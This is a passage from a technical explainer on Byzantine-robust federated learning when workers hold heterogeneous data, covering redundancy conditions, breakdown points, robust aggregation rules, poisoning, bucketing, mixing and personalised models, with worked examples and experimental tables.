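The argument that gradients are easier to agree on than orders assumes that honest gradients scatter around a single true value. If honest workers hold different kinds of data, such as records of patients at different hospitals, their true gradients differ too. More data reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove this difference. The usual target is then the honest optimum, the θ that minimises the average loss of the honest workers.

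Suppose four workers have the losses (θ − x)²/2 with x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and any one of them may be Byzantine. The honest optimum is the mean of the three honest values of x. It is 2 if the worker with x = 0 is Byzantine, 5/3 or 4/3 if one of the middle two is, and 1 if the worker with x = 3 is. The server receives the same messages in all four cases. Outputting 1.5 minimizes the worst-case error, which is 0.5. The gradients contain no noise, so larger batches and momentum can't help.

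Classical agreement can be solved exactly on the same four inputs. Four nodes can tolerate one Byzantine node, and because the honest inputs differ, unanimity permits any common decision, such as 0. Learning is harder here because the output must be close to a point that depends on which workers are honest.

### When exact recovery is possible

The server can still find the exact honest optimum if the honest workers' data overlap enough. The condition is called 2f-redundancy, which means that every group of n − 2f honest workers has the same optimum as all the honest workers together. Gupta and Vaidya proved in 2020 that a deterministic algorithm can always find the honest optimum if and only if this condition holds. The example above violates it. If the honest workers hold 0, 1 and 2, their optimum is 1, but the optimum for the first two alone is 0.5.

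Fitting a straight line is a case where the condition holds. Suppose each of four workers has one point. Three workers are honest, and their points are exactly on an unknown line. The fourth may report a false point. Any two honest points determine the line, so the server looks for a line through at least three of the four points. At least two of those three are honest, so it is the right line. The workers have different data and send different gradients during training, but one choice of slope and intercept fits all the honest data.

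*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, by Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), uses the fact that under 2f-redundancy, the honest optimum also minimises every honest worker's own loss. The proof is short for differentiable losses. At the honest optimum, the gradients of any n − 2f honest workers sum to zero, and so do those of any n − 2f + 1. Adding a worker to a group of n − 2f therefore leaves the sum at zero, so that worker's gradient is zero.

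This suggests an algorithm that needs no server. Each node keeps its estimate among the minimisers of its own loss, discards the f received estimates farthest from its own, and moves towards the rest. Gupta and colleagues proved that this algorithm reaches the exact optimum in a synchronous network if the average honest loss is strongly convex and few enough nodes are Byzantine. Their condition requires that fewer than about one in seven nodes be Byzantine, even for the best-behaved losses.

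According to *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021), 2f-redundancy holds trivially when all workers have the same data distribution. With different distributions, it still holds if the data of any n − 2f honest workers are enough to solve the whole problem. But real measurements contain noise, and if the points lie only roughly on a line, each pair gives a slightly different line.

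### Approximate redundancy

Liu and colleagues therefore allow the optimum of any n − f workers to move by up to ε when up to f of them drop out. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below the smallest ε that satisfies this condition, and that an error of 2ε is achievable.

The lower bound uses a Byzantine worker whose value mirrors an honest worker's. Suppose the honest workers hold 0, 1 and 3, so their optimum is 4/3. Without the third worker it would be 1/2, which is 5/6 lower. The Byzantine worker pretends to hold −2. The optimum of −2, 0 and 1 is −1/3, which is 5/6 below 1/2. Either group could be the honest one, and their optima are 5/3 apart, so any output is at least 5/6 away from one of them. This is worse than the 0.5 in the first example because the Byzantine worker can choose its value to do the most harm. Pretending to hold −100 would be less effective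 if the server is given ε = 5/6, since it could then rule out any group whose optimum moves too far when one worker is removed.

To achieve 2ε, the server collects every worker's complete loss function and finds the optimum of every group of n − f workers. It then checks how far each optimum moves when f more workers drop out, and outputs the one that moves least. The honest group's optimum moves by at most ε, so the chosen one does too. The chosen group and the honest group share at least n − 2f workers, and the optimum of these shared workers is within ε of both groups' optima, so the output is within 2ε of the honest optimum. Liu and colleagues note that this takes too much computation to be practical. With 100 workers and f = 10, the server would have to check 17 trillion groups.

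### Measuring how much the workers differ

Results about gradient descent usually describe heterogeneity by how much the gradients differ. Let Q̄ be the average loss of the h honest workers, whose own losses are Qᵢ. They satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every θ,

(1/h) Σᵢ ‖∇Qᵢ(θ) − ∇Q̄(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇Q̄(θ)‖².

The left-hand side is the variance of the honest gradients. G limits the variance at the honest optimum, where the average gradient is zero but individual gradients may not be, because workers can have different optima. B limits how fast the variance grows away from the optimum, as it does when some workers' losses are steeper than others. In the first example, if three honest workers hold 0, 1 and 2, their gradients are θ, θ − 1 and θ − 2. The variance is 2/3 at every θ, so G² = 2/3 and B = 0.

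Many earlier analyses assumed B = 0, which excludes even simple regression problems. *Robust Distributed Learning: Tight Error Bounds and Breakdown Point under Data Heterogeneity* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. One worker's loss is θ²/2 and another's is constant, because its only data point has an input of zero. Their gradients are θ and 0, with variance θ²/4, which no fixed G² can bound. The condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1, because the average gradient is θ/2.

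### The breakdown point

With a trusted server, the limit on the Byzantine share was one half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved that heterogeneity lowers it. No algorithm can guarantee a bounded error for all losses that satisfy the dissimilarity condition unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

If B² = 3, for example, the limit is one fifth. A system of ten workers, two of them Byzantine, shows why. Six workers have constant losses, two have the loss θ²/2, and two have (θ − z)²/2. The honest optimum is 0 if the last two are Byzantine and z if the two with θ²/2 are. The six workers with constant losses always send zero gradients, so they don't help the server tell these cases apart. The other four are split two against two, the same tie that makes n > 2f necessary.

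This example satisfies the dissimilarity condition with G = 0 and B² = 3, however far z is from 0. In either case, a quarter of the honest workers send some gradient v and the rest send 0, so their average is v/4 and their variance is 3‖v‖²/16, which is three times the squared length of the average. Every honest worker's loss is lowest at the honest optimum, so a shared minimum is not enough for exact recovery. 2f-redundancy fails because every θ is an optimum for the six workers with constant losses.

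Below the breakdown point, a smaller error remains. For strongly convex losses with minimum curvature μ, the excess loss that an algorithm can guarantee is at least

(1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

The bound includes G² because, when workers' gradients differ, the honest optimum depends on which workers are honest. A smaller μ makes the bound larger because errors have the largest effect on flat losses. The middle fraction grows without limit near the breakdown point. With ten workers and f = 1, it is 1/8 for B = 0, 1/5 for B² = 3 and 1 for B² = 7.

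Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues ran an experiment in which each worker had images of only one handwritten digit. Ten honest workers trained a simple classifier together with one to nine Byzantine workers that reversed their gradients. They tested four robust rules, each applied after nearest-neighbour mixing. All four failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

### What a robust rule can achieve

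With an (f, κ)-robust rule and exact gradients, the average squared gradient of the honest loss settles at no more than

κG² / (1 − κB²),

provided that κB² < 1. If κ has its smallest possible value, f/(n − 2f), this expression becomes fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f), which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Known rules come within a constant factor of that κ, so they reach the best order of error but may fail before the theoretical breakdown point. The proof also allows training to take up to 1/(1 − κB²) times as many steps, or ten times as many if κB² = 0.9. Whether this slowdown is unavoidable is an open question.

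Ruan and colleagues extended the analysis to stochastic gradients with variance at most σ². Noise adds a second term of order κσ²/(1 − κB²), which worker momentum removes. The G² term remains, because averaging a worker's gradients over time doesn't change which data it has. They also proved that neither bound can be improved using (f, κ)-robustness alone, though a particular rule may do better. For any κ with κB² < 1, they constructed a rule that satisfies the definition but makes the largest permitted error in a harmful direction at every step.

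The choice of rule matters more as B grows. With ten workers and f = 1, the lower bounds on κ given earlier are 0.125 for the trimmed mean and 0.8 for the medians. When B² = 1, the bound is 0.14G² for κ = 0.125 and 4G² for κ = 0.8.

Ruan and colleagues separated the two sources of error by training a digit classifier on 17 honest workers with no attack. When the workers had very different data and large batches, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules still did noticeably worse than averaging. When the data were similar and each batch contained only one image, momentum improved the rules from much worse than averaging to about as good.

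### Which differences more data can remove

G and B are usually assumptions, and it is hard to know their values in advance. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, instead derived them for regression. In their linear model, each honest worker i has its own true parameters θᵢ* and draws τ fresh samples in every round. The variance of the honest gradients then has three sources:

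- The true parameters differ between workers. This contributes a term proportional to the average of ‖θᵢ* − θⱼ*‖² over all pairs of honest workers, however many samples they draw.
- The labels contain noise. This contribution shrinks like 1/τ, although it grows with the number of parameters.
- Each worker's sample of inputs differs by chance from the others'. This plays the part of B², and it also shrinks like 1/τ.

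With enough samples per round, κB² is therefore small for any fixed κ, and the guarantee applies to any Byzantine share below one half. But an error of order κ times the first term remains. Toso and colleagues also assume that the inputs have the same covariance at every worker. This excludes the example with six constant losses, where most workers' inputs are zero and more samples would change nothing. Their result shows how to remove the part of B that comes from small samples, but not the part that comes from workers having different kinds of input.

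### Poisoned data and honest minorities

A worker can run its program correctly and still do harm. Suppose someone inserts false records into a worker's data, changing its x from the true value of 1 to 3. The worker now sends θ − 3, as an honest worker with x = 3 would. Recomputing the gradient from the worker's data would give the same result, so replay and spot checks don't catch this attack. Gaucher and colleagues write that Byzantine workers "cannot be distinguished from honest clients with outlying losses".

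Treating every outlier as an attacker can exclude honest workers' data. Suppose ten hospitals train a model, and only one of them treats a certain rare disease. For some parameter, that hospital sends a gradient of 10 and the other nine send 0. With f = 1, any (f, κ)-robust rule must output 0, because the nine hospitals that sent 0 could be the whole honest group. The plain mean would be 1. If this continues, the model never learns from the patients of the hospital that sent 10. The same applies to any group of up to f honest workers that differs from an otherwise unanimous majority.

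Without such a majority, a similar limit holds for losses with one parameter. Liu's survey explains Su and Vaidya's result that no algorithm can always minimise the average honest loss. An algorithm can instead minimise a weighted average of the honest losses, but it can guarantee a substantial weight for at most h − f of the h honest workers. With three honest workers and one Byzantine worker, one honest worker may get almost no weight.

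*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), measured the effect on digit classification. In the first test, 20 workers had no attackers among them, and some digits were much rarer than others. In the second, 5 of 25 workers were Byzantine and all copied the same honest worker, which gave its data extra weight. No filter can recognise such copies as false, because they are genuine honest gradients. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

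| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, different data | Copying, similar data | Copying, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The models that reach 80–90% accuracy without an attack have learned only the two or three most common digits, so they are worse than these accuracies suggest. Larger batches don't solve this, because a worker with only sevens computes a gradient for sevens however many images it uses.

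Centred clipping did much better than the medians and Krum. It starts from a guess of the average, caps the length of each vector's difference from that guess, and adds the mean of the capped differences to the guess. An honest worker with unusual data therefore keeps some influence, but so does an attacker. The result also depends on the initial guess and the cap.

### Mixing vectors before aggregation

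Another remedy is to make the vectors more alike before the server applies a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server randomly divides the vectors into groups of s and averages each group. This divides the variance by s, but one Byzantine vector can corrupt its whole group's average. With 20 workers, two of them Byzantine, groups of two raise the Byzantine share from 10% to as much as 20%. With groups of five, two of the four averages may be corrupt, which is more than any rule can tolerate.

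Nearest-neighbour mixing, described above, does not use random groups. In the earlier example with four vectors at −1 and six at +1, the median is 1 but the honest mean is 0.11. Mixing replaces each −1 with the average of four −1s and five +1s, which is 0.11, and each +1 with the average of six +1s and three −1s, which is 0.33. The median is then 0.33, so the error falls from 0.89 to 0.22.

Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods in *Fixing by Mixing*. They trained a digit classifier on 17 workers with very different data, four of them Byzantine, under five attacks. One of these was label flipping, in which the Byzantine workers compute their gradients on wrongly labelled images. Averaging without Byzantine workers reached 98%. The table gives the best accuracy during training, in percent:

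| Rule | Worst attack: rule alone | With bucketing | With mixing | Label flipping: rule alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 36 | 70 | 13 | 56 | 93 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 40 | 75 | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19 | 43 | 75 | 33 | 70 | 93 |
| Trimmed mean | 27 | 43 | 79 | 37 | 70 | 95 |

Every rule's worst-case accuracy was highest with mixing, which also made label flipping fairly harmless. But the worst attack still lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points or more. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use peak accuracy, and a server without clean test data wouldn't know when accuracy peaked.

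Mixing compares every pair of vectors, so its computation grows like dn², as Krum's does. It guarantees an error of order (f/n)G², which is the best possible when B = 0 but doesn't vanish. Mixing also doesn't help the hospital with the rare disease. Each of the nine zeros is averaged with the other eight and stays at 0, while the 10 is averaged with eight zeros and becomes 1.11. The median is still 0, as (f, κ)-robustness requires.

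### Personalised models

Workers with different data may not need the same model. In the first example, each worker could use θ = x and ignore the others. No Byzantine worker could then affect its model, but the worker would learn nothing from other workers' data.

A compromise is to train a common model c with a robust rule and let each worker minimise

Qᵢ(θ) + (w/2)‖θ − c‖²,

where the weight w determines how closely it follows c. For the loss (θ − x)²/2, the result is (x + wc)/(1 + w). With w = 1 and c = 1.5, the worker with x = 3 ends at 2.25. If an attack moves c by 0.5, this worker's model moves by only 0.25.

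Such a worker's model also reflects part of what makes its data unusual, even if the robust rule ignored that part when training c. But a worker with few samples can't estimate its own optimum well, so it needs a large w, which makes it more exposed to errors in c. If a worker's own data are poisoned, a small w leaves it with a poisoned model. Personalisation also gives up agreement, so it is unsuitable when the nodes need one common model.

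Workers with similar data could instead form clusters and train one model per cluster. The condition n > 2f must then hold within each cluster. Two Byzantine workers among 100 are a minor threat to a common model, but if both join a cluster with two honest workers, that cluster no longer has an honest majority. Small minorities, which have the most to gain from a model of their own, are therefore the easiest to outnumber.
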